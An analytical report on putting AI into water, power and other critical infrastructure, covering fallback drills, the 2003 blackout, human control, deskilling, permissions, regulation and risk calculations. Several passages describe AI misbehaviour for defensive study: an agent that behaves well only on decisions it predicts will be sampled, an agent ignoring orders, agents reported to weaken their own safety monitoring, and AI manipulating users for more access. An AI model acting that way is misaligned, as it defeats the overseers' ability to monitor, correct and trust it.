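| Spare stock and capacity | Covers short outages | Large reduction, because people can pause or disconnect parts of the system | Buys time but doesn't restore lost abilities |
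| Rehearsed operation without AI | Large reduction, because the fallback doesn't use the model | Some reduction, because a company can disconnect and keep working | Large reduction |

Diversity is the cheapest of these for a buyer with several suppliers, who can ask what AI each one uses and avoid depending on suppliers that all use the same one. It is the least useful for a town with one water company. Stockpiling works for chlorine and spare parts, but nobody can store much electricity for weeks, so grids need spare generators and lines instead. Jackson recommends both slack and looser coupling, but points out that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on having little slack and tight coupling. For example, a company that adopts AI so that it can hold only two days of stock would lose much of the benefit if it held twenty.

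Drills are the best way to deal with the difficulty of switching back from AI, because they test whether people can still do it. A plant that ran without AI for one day every three months would lose about 1.1% of AI's annual savings (4 days out of 365), and would also bear the cost of training and any mistakes. A drill on a quiet day with every expert present will make the fallback look better than it is, so some drills should come at short notice or during a busy season. Drills should also last long enough to use up any stock that hides a problem. Where no human team could do the AI's work, such as adjusting cooling settings every few minutes, the fallback has to be a conventional program, and the drill should test that instead.

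Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep such fallbacks even where they are expensive to maintain alongside AI or less efficient. Jackson also wants data centre operators to be able to stop one customer's AI without shutting down the whole building.

Regular drills at a water plant help a town keep the ability to switch off the plant's AI, but they don't settle the larger question that Kulveit and colleagues raise, which is how residents can keep their influence over a government that no longer needs their taxes. Voting rights, ownership and competition law matter more for preserving that influence.

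Somebody still has to pay for the drills and stocks, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Grid operators already pay power stations to stand ready in case the largest generator fails, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Regulators could treat a utility's ability to run without AI the same way, by requiring it, testing it and letting the utility charge for it.

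## Whether people keep control of the AI they connect

Drills and spare stock let a utility manage without its AI, but someone must first notice that the AI has gone wrong and decide to stop it. The case for integration therefore depends on human control. A person controls an AI's action if they have the information to see what the AI is doing, the time to step in before it does harm, the skill to judge the action and take over, and the authority to refuse or reverse it.

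Keeping a human in the loop, as official guidance often recommends, guarantees only that somebody has formal authority. If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In a real control room the conditions also tend to fail together, because an emergency floods the screens, leaves less time and calls for skills nobody has used for months. Good supervision on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence that the operator will have control in an emergency.

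### What the operators in Ohio didn't know

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room staff did not realise that their alarm software had stopped working.

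| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No warning tells the operators that it has failed |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected | The operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | The backup computer fails too, because the stalled program had moved to it intact | An automatic page alerts the computer staff, who don't tell the operators |
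| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects | The operators don't notice |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main machine | They think they have fixed it, but the alarms are still dead |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and disconnect | Callers report trouble that the operators' own screens don't show |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working | This is the first they have heard of it |
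| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects and the failure starts to spread | It is too late to prevent the blackout |

FirstEnergy's computers still had most of the data the operators needed, and they went on collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known the alarms had failed, they could have slowly checked the screens by hand. But a broken alarm is as silent as a working one when nothing is wrong. Engineers can program an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

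In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automatic plants, Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working, and pointed out that good automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, a controller that keeps the level steady will run the pump harder, and the level will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. An AI that is better at holding readings steady may hide a leak for longer. Staff can guard against this by watching both the readings and how hard the equipment is working to maintain them.

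The blackout involved no AI, and the alarm failure does not fully explain it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the grid industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures of people and organisations, including poor tree-trimming. The operators also received accurate information by telephone, but they discounted it because it conflicted with their own system's outdated display. That display did more harm than a blank screen might have done. A utility that gives its staff an AI's summary of the plant has to expect them to react the same way when a field engineer calls to say that something looks wrong.

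### Finding broken feedback before an accident

Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such gaps in advance. STPA treats a plant as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller bases its commands on a process model, which is its representation of what the process is doing. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

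In this analysis, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control loops. For each command, they ask whether it could cause danger if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Then they work backwards around the loop to find out why that might happen.

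At FirstEnergy, the missing command was an order to cut off some customers around Cleveland. The operators did not give it because they believed the grid was sound. Their feedback had stopped, and nothing showed them that it had. An engineer who followed the arrow from the grid back to the operators would have had to ask what the operators would see if the alarms failed.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied the method to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors online chats and flags possible bomb threats. Officers check a sample of the agent's decisions and adjust its instructions. The analysis turned up two faults in the feedback and commands:

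- The agent can predict which decisions the officers will sample. It follows its instructions for those and not for others, so the officers believe it works well and don't correct it.
- The officers decide to look for new patterns, but testing and approval delay the update. Threats that fit the new patterns go unnoticed in the meantime.

To prevent misleading feedback, the officers would have to choose which decisions to check at random, after the agent had made them and in a way it couldn't learn about. Checking a larger sample wouldn't be enough if the agent could still predict the sample. A water works might have a similar problem if staff learned the chlorine level only from the software that sets it. A separate sensor with its own display would fix that.

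Barrett and colleagues invented the case, so it illustrates what the method can find but not how often such faults occur. They acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every danger, and they leave open whether STPA would work for AI far more capable than its supervisors. Interference with monitoring is already a practical concern. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

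### Too fast for a person

When lightning or a tree causes a short circuit on a power line, a protective relay detects the high current and low voltage and opens the circuit breakers. The relay can do this in less than a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice that long just to press a button when an expected light comes on, and much longer to work out which of several thousand breakers to open. Engineers therefore decide in advance what the relay should do, and nobody approves each operation.

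The final stage of the 2003 blackout was also too fast for people to stop. After the fourth line disconnected, the failure took about seven minutes to spread from Ohio across much of the northeast, and most of the lines and generators that disconnected did so in the last three minutes. The task force says people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started.

But the operators had an hour before that, from the loss of the first line at 15:05 to the loss of the fourth just before 16:06. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. The operators couldn't use that hour because they didn't know they were losing lines.

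A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm

Suppose an AI sets the chlorine dose too high and the water takes three hours to reach the first customer. If an independent sensor raises an alarm in 5 minutes, and the operator needs 30 minutes to find the cause and 10 to correct it, the dose is corrected within 45 minutes and the town is safe. If staff rely on a daily laboratory sample, they will probably be too late, however quickly they act.

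When operators have to take over a plant, understanding what it is doing often takes the longest. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to decide without that knowledge. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if the process could safely be left for several minutes, and that well-practised responses could sometimes gain time in faster failures. For failures that develop within seconds, designers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

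Automatic protection can go wrong too. In the 2003 blackout, many backup relays disconnected lines that were overloaded but had no short circuit, which made the blackout spread faster and further. Engineers could at least work out why afterwards, because each relay followed a simple rule. The need for speed is a reason to use automatic devices, but it doesn't show that they should be AI.

AI can also make a slow job too fast to supervise. A planner who chose one switching plan an hour had time to discuss it with a colleague. If an AI produces sixty plans an hour for the same planner to approve, the planner has one minute for each. Barrett and colleagues note that a supervisor who can't react quickly enough has to predict what the AI will do, and may predict it badly.

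### What happens to skill

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the hard ones. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may handle them like a beginner. Yet that operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never gain the same knowledge.

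Watching is a poor way to keep a skill. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

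The best-known measurement of this effect with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Afterwards, the AI was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

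Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one such growth in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations performed without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are more plausible. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, largely because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they had room for more patients from the waiting list. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the workload might have caused the decline. The patients also differed between the periods, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. Detection rates fell most at the centres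 where they had been highest, which can happen simply because an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

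| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, while using AI on other days | Unaided, after AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The percentages can be compared within each row but not between countries, because the Norwegian trial counted growths of any type that were at least 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted only one type. In Norway, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, but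 does not exclude a smaller fall.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss is temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. Experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

If the loss is temporary, a utility that plans to retire its AI faces less risk, because its operators can recover their skills over the following weeks. An operator whose AI fails without warning is more like the Polish doctors, who had to work without AI while they were still used to having it. The operator may be worse off, since the doctors had regular days without AI. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. A simulator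 can't teach people about faults nobody has thought of, so they also need to learn general strategies for diagnosing problems.

The Polish figures also show how comparing work with and without AI can overstate its benefits. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors found growths in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, but they had found them in 28.4% before it was introduced. A utility that compares shifts with and without AI a year after installation could mistake its operators' lost skill for the AI's contribution. It should record how well they perform before it switches the AI on.

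### Authority that people don't use

An operator with the authority to overrule an AI may still not do it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, those students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about two-thirds of the time. Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias.

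Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This result is more relevant to a control room than the students' mistakes because the radiologists were doing their own job, although they weren't treating real patients and may have taken less care.

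People also sometimes trust machines too little. Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors disliked the AI's sound signal and that its false alarms could be tiring. They suggest that experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Whether people trust a machine too much or too little, the danger is that they don't know when its advice is good. Telling operators to be more sceptical could make them reject more of the good advice.

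Refusing also has to be safe for the person who does it. If FirstEnergy's operators had cut power to part of Cleveland, they would have been answerable for a deliberate blackout, and nobody would have seen the larger one it prevented. The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines. Operators who stop an AI on reasonable suspicion need similar protection, even if they turn out to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues add that managers may resist a necessary shutdown because they have staked their reputations on the AI, as well as because of the cost of losing it.

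### The disputed case of Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. The headline therefore makes AI's part sound more certain and central than the account does. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

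American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

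All of these statements could be true. The software may have worked as designed on outdated records, and a person may have approved the target because the system presented it. Outdated records could also have misled analysts who had no AI, so the public evidence can't show how much difference the AI made. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the developer commented in March, long before the officials gave their account.

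An investigator can learn little about control just from the fact that a human made the final decision. The investigator would also need to know what that person could see, how long they had, whether they knew how to check for civilians and what would have happened if they had refused. Time alone might have been a serious constraint. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If a proper check takes one person an hour, 1,000 checks in a day would keep about 42 people busy around the clock. Nobody outside the military knows how many people were checking. Before a utility installs an AI adviser, it can estimate the staff hours needed for review by multiplying the expected number of recommendations by the time a careful review takes.

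### Supervising limits and goals

Advocates of integration can reply that people don't need to approve every action. People can instead set the AI's goal and limits, then check the results. Engineers have supervised relays this way for generations, and Google's operators did much the same when they let AI run data centre cooling.

Bainbridge reached a similar view from the opposite direction. If a computer decides faster than people can and takes more into account, they can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge doubted that people could do even this when the computer was there because human judgement wasn't good enough. That doubt is too strong for processes whose results are easier to judge than the decisions behind them. An operator may not know why an AI chose a combination of pump speeds but can still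 read the pressure and the chlorine level.

Supervising limits changes what the four conditions require.

| Condition | To supervise each action | To supervise limits and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the AI is about to do, and why | Readings from instruments that the AI can't alter |
| Time | Enough to review every action | Enough to revise a limit or goal; a separate device handles anything faster |
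| Skill | Judging each decision | Setting sound limits, and running the plant when a limit trips |
| Authority | Refusing an action | Tightening the limits or removing the AI, which must not be able to change them |

The second column is much more realistic for an AI that acts every few seconds, but people can get limits wrong. Before the 2003 blackout, engineers had chosen relay settings to protect individual lines and generators, but the task force found that nobody had coordinated those settings to keep a failure from spreading across the region. For the same reason, a utility's own limits may not stop failures that spread between companies.

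Goals are harder to supervise than limits. Barrett and colleagues point out that tests may miss a misalignment that matters only in certain conditions. Suppose a water company tells an AI to save electricity while keeping chlorine above a minimum at the plant's outlet. The AI might pump less often, leaving water in distant pipes long enough to lose its chlorine. Readings at the outlet would stay normal, so staff would find the problem only if they thought to sample water at the far end of the network.

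People can also be wrong when they overrule an AI. In one version of the intelligence agency's case, the agent realises that an order to flag every use of a certain word would give the officers too many false alarms, so it ignores the order. The officers force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. But the officers can't tell whether an agent is disobeying because it knows better or because its goal is wrong. It would be safer for the agent to explain its objection and leave the decision to them, even though they will sometimes decide badly.

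Supervising an AI's limits and goals is enough when people can name the dangerous states in advance, instruments outside the AI's control can detect them, and a separate device can make the process safe before harm occurs. People must also check the wider results often enough to catch a goal that is slightly wrong. Chlorine dosing can meet these requirements with ordinary equipment and regular sampling. Switching operations on a regional power grid often can't, because no simple device can tell whether an action is safe, and disconnecting the wrong line may itself spread the failure. A qualified person still has to examine each of those actions, so the AI can act only as fast as that person can review them.

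## Deciding how much access to give

Chlorine dosing is much easier to supervise than switching circuits on a regional grid, so a single rule for all AI in infrastructure would be too strict for some jobs and too lax for others. Most expert advice falls between a ban and unrestricted integration. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) tells operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Thapa and colleagues would make bounded deployment the default for any action that is high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible.

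On its own, the NSA's rule would let an operator go straight to autonomous control if the expected benefit looked large enough. Thapa and colleagues would require the operator to start with limited authority, however large the benefit. Their rule is better because an operator can measure benefits within months but may need decades to learn how likely a disaster was.

### What nine security agencies advise

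In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from the United States and six allied countries, advise operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is still the better choice, the agencies prefer that the plant push data out to it, so that the AI has no persistent access to the plant. They would limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

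Pushing data out of the plant works well for an AI that only gives advice. But an AI that changes a setpoint needs a connection back in, unless it runs inside the plant. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site without a continuous internet connection. Running the AI that way would close off one route for intruders, but it could still make mistakes, so the plant would also need hard limits.

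The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them. They suggest requiring a person to step in at set points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. This is more realistic than having a person approve every action, but that person still needs the information, time, skill and authority to do something useful.

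The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible answers. This doesn't rule out a relay that stops a pump, or a language model that explains a fault code to an engineer. A model that ranks alarms is a less clear case. It doesn't start or stop anything, but it influences which danger a tired operator looks at first, so a cautious utility would treat the ranking as a safety decision. Models have improved since the agencies wrote this, but a better average score doesn't show how often a model would fail at one plant's safety decisions.

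Operators can also protect themselves through their contracts with vendors. The agencies, whose guidance is all voluntary, recommend contracts that require the vendor to explain where its product uses AI and to let the operator switch those features off. They also want vendors who find that their AI can give improper advice to warn customers.

### Removing access that a task doesn't need

Stix and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide what an AI may do. They look in turn at its deployment context, affordances and permissions. The right-hand column applies their questions to a waterworks.

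| What to examine | Questions to ask | An AI that sets the chlorine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Are the stakes high? Could a failure spread to other systems? | Yes to both, because unsafe water would reach homes and hospitals |
| Affordances | Does the task need this access? What else could the AI do with it? | It needs one setpoint, while an engineer's login would also let it reprogram the pump |
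| Permissions | What is the least authority that is enough? What would less human oversight gain and risk? | It may change the dose within a fixed range, a few times an hour |

They also expect that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. To prepare for this, a utility can bar the operators who work with the AI from widening its permissions and send requests for more access to people who have no contact with it.

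*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to find permissions worth removing. The operator gives the AI realistic questions from its future job and studies the wrong answers. The operator then removes any permission the AI would need to carry out a wrong answer but not the right one.

In one example, an intelligence agency's AI has to summarise notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst with a lower clearance, but some lines have no classification marking. The AI should leave those lines out, propose markings for them and ask a qualified person to review its proposals. It would be wrong for the AI to edit the markings itself or include the unmarked lines in its summary. Removing its permissions for those two actions prevents both errors and still lets it do the task correctly.

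A water utility could ask what to do when a chlorine sensor suddenly reads zero. The right answer is to compare the reading with a second sensor's and alert the operator. Repeatedly raising the dose until the reading recovers would be dangerous, so the utility could have the controller refuse any large increase unless both sensors agree.

The method can only reveal mistakes that the questions provoke. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that tests may be unrealistic and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. A perfect score would therefore be a poor reason to give an AI more permissions.

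Thapa and colleagues add that designers should build such limits into the system. They suggest read-only modes, authority that grows in stages, and a separation between software that advises and software that acts. They would also put an intermediary between the AI and its tools. For the dosing AI, this could be a small conventional program that accepts only requests for a new dose and rejects any dose outside the permitted range.

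### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the areas covered as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, keep records and ensure that people can oversee and stop them.

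These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. AI in certain regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

The same regulation clarifies what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't count, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An AI that tunes pumps to save electricity probably wouldn't count if the worst it could do was waste power, but one that sets the chlorine dose probably would, even if its vendor called it an optimiser. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains practical examples but came out in May, before the definition changed.

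A vendor that has sold at least one unit of a controller before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private water company could therefore install an exempt controller in 2029. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to keep selling an old design when a safer one would have to meet the full requirements.

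North America's binding grid rules can apply to AI without mentioning it. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The cybersecurity standards cover programmable devices whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, which may well include an AI that operators rely on in real time. Other NERC standards require certified people to staff the main control rooms.

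American nuclear rules have long been stricter. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and no one may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without an operator's knowledge and consent. This comes close to requiring a human in the loop. But a 2025 executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, so a plant owner has to check which version is in force.

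American water utilities have had much more freedom than nuclear operators, so their own judgement matters more. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyber risks. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued.

### A water utility's choice

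Suppose a water utility could use AI to give advice only, to change settings under supervision, or to control treatment autonomously. The figures below are invented. The added chance is how much AI raises the yearly probability of a severe event, such as contaminated water reaching a city.

| | Advice only | Supervised control | Autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $2m | $3m | $3.5m |
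| Added yearly chance of a severe event | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Net value if the event costs $500m | $1.75m | $2m | $1m |
| Net value if the event costs $2bn | $1m | −$1m | −$6.5m |

The net value is the yearly benefit minus the added chance of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. For supervised control and a $500 million loss, it is $3 million − 0.2% × $500 million = $2 million.

Supervised control is the best choice if a severe event would cost $500 million, but at $2 billion advice alone is best. Moving from advice to supervised control brings in another $1 million a year and adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk of a severe event, so it pays only if the event would cost less than $1 million ÷ 0.15%, or about $667 million. By the same method, autonomous control is best below about $167 million, and above $4 billion the utility should use no AI. The utility can therefore choose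 without a precise estimate of the loss, as long as it has a good idea of which range the loss falls in.

The calculation needs to count everyone's losses. If the utility could never have to pay more than $100 million, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, and it counted only its own losses, it would favour autonomous control, worth $3 million a year, over supervised control at $2.8 million and advice at $1.95 million. Residents would bear the rest of the loss, so a regulator should reject a calculation that leaves out their share.

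If the utility instead fitted a pump that couldn't deliver a dangerous dose, and this cut the worst loss to $100 million, the three figures would be the same, but autonomous control really would be the best choice. A utility that wants to give its AI more freedom should usually start by making the equipment less dangerous.

### How other assumptions change the ranking

The next table keeps the $500 million loss, except where utilities share a model, and changes one assumption at a time.

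| Assumption | Advice only | Supervised control | Autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.75m | $2m | $1m |
| AI also prevents accidents | $2m | $3m | $2.25m |
| 100 utilities share one model | $1.5m | $1m | −$1.5m |
| All the added chances are ten times lower | $1.98m | $2.9m | $3.25m |
| All the added chances are ten times higher | −$0.5m | −$7m | −$21.5m |

The second row assumes that AI also prevents some severe events, lowering their yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points when it gives advice, 0.2 when it acts under supervision and 0.25 when it acts on its own. These reductions cancel the risk added by advice and supervised control, and halve the risk added by autonomous control. Supervised control would then be worth $3 million a year even if a severe event cost $2 billion. But if cheaper equipment, such as the chlorine monitor that Walkerton lacked, would prevent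 an accident, the utility shouldn't count preventing it as a benefit of AI.

For the shared model, suppose half of the added chance of failure comes from failures that hit all 100 utilities at once. The utilities would then compete for the same repair crews and bottled water, so each might lose $1.5 billion instead of $500 million. The average loss per event rises to $1 billion, and limiting the model to advice becomes the best choice. If all 100 utilities chose supervised control, the country would face a 0.1% chance each year of losing $150 billion in a single event.

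That figure would not appear in any utility's own accounts, so a regulator has to work it out. The regulator has little evidence to use. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 157 relevant to new abilities for attack and defence, but only 23 to how AI failures spread between systems.

A utility that has no idea which row of probabilities is right can compare the most that each choice could cost it relative to the best choice in hindsight. If the chances turned out to be low, autonomous control would have been best, and the utility could miss out on about $1.3 million a year with advice or $3.25 million with no AI. If the chances turned out to be high, using no AI would have been best, and supervised control could cost it $7 million and autonomous control $21.5 million. By this measure, advice is the most cautious choice, even compared with a ban.

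If the true chances could range only from half to double the estimates, supervised control would be slightly better, with a largest possible regret of $0.5 million against about $0.6 million for advice. Evidence that narrows the uncertainty can therefore justify more access even if the best estimate of the risk stays the same.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In expected-value terms, a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $500 million is equivalent to a bill of $1 million every year. Critics can fairly object that no town experiences this average. A town either has safe water or has a disaster, and later savings don't bring back anyone who died. Small yearly chances also add up, so the chance of at least one disaster over 30 years is about 6% if the yearly chance is 0.2%, and about 14% if it is 0.5%.

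A utility can meet this objection by setting a ceiling on the chance of irreversible harm and comparing the benefits of only those options that fall below it. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. If the severe event in the example could kill that many, all three uses of AI would exceed this limit, since even advice adds 0.05%. The utility would have to reduce the danger before using AI for that job, however much money AI could save.

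The ceiling should apply to the plant's total risk, because disasters that AI would have prevented are just as irreversible as those it causes. If a plant is already above the ceiling and an AI would lower the total, rejecting the AI would leave people in more danger.

Expected value can also include the benefit of being able to reverse a decision. Suppose supervised control is equally likely to add 0.02% or 0.38% to the yearly risk, an average of 0.2%, and tests will show which. With a $500 million loss, supervised control is worth $2.9 million a year in the good case and $1.1 million in the bad one. A utility that can't go back gets $2 million on average. If it can return to advice, worth $1.75 million, in the bad case, it averages (2.9 + 1.75) ÷ 2, or about $2.3 million. The ability to go back is therefore worth about $325,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of training and spare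 equipment.

### Evidence that should justify more access

If a severe event would cost the water utility $2 billion, supervised control is better than advice only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of one. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 3,000 plant-years without a severe event. A utility that wants to widen an AI's access sooner has to rely mainly on tests.

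CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems that include real hardware but don't serve customers. The AI should enter the working plant only after that, and then for further testing. Thapa and colleagues suggest five criteria for judging whether safeguards would work in real infrastructure. A water utility could turn them into tests like these:

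| Criterion | Result to ask for |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | In a drill, staff or a device correct a dangerous dose before the water leaves the plant |
| Explanations that help operators decide | Operators reject nearly all the wrong recommendations that managers have planted among real ones |
| Resistance to attack | The dose stays safe when testers falsify a sensor and a manual at the same time |
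| Supply-chain security | Staff can identify every component of the AI and restore its previous version |
| Incident response | Staff can disconnect the AI, preserve its records and run the plant without it |

A utility should insist on all five. Thapa and colleagues point out, for instance, that knowing where a model came from doesn't show that it behaves safely.

Accuracy figures can mislead when faults are rare. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a generator develops a serious fault once in 1,000 days. An AI checks it daily, catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Over 1,000 days it will give, on average, about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. The maintenance crew might learn to ignore the AI, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise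 it as 99% accurate.

Some of the evidence that utilities need doesn't exist yet. Thapa and colleagues call for research on six problems:

- attack tests that include old equipment and operators' real procedures
- advice that shows which manuals and records support it
- ways to trace everything an AI depends on
- monitors that enforce limits while the AI runs
- designs that keep its authority limited and reversible
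- joint plans for incidents that affect several organisations

Decisions about access probably need realistic attack tests most urgently. Researchers often assume they can examine a model fully and repeat experiments offline, but a water plant runs continuously, and its operators may not be able to look inside the vendor's product.

When the tests go well, the utility should widen access one step at a time. It might allow a larger dosing range at one plant while keeping the AI's other permissions the same. If something then goes wrong, staff will probably know which change to reverse.

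### What should trigger withdrawal

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to systems without AI. They mention poor performance and unsafe outputs, but a utility should also respond to changes that make its earlier evidence out of date.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI's outputs fall below the agreed safety or performance threshold | Return to conventional control until staff find the cause |
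| The vendor replaces the model, or the plant changes its process | Return to advice only and repeat the tests |
| An independent sensor or a physical limit stops working | Suspend the AI's control until staff repair it |
| The same model fails dangerously at another plant | Suspend its control until the vendor shows that the fault can't occur here |
| Staff fail a drill in running the plant without AI | Restore their skills before the AI gets any more authority |
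| The AI goes beyond its permissions or interferes with monitoring | Disconnect it and preserve its records |

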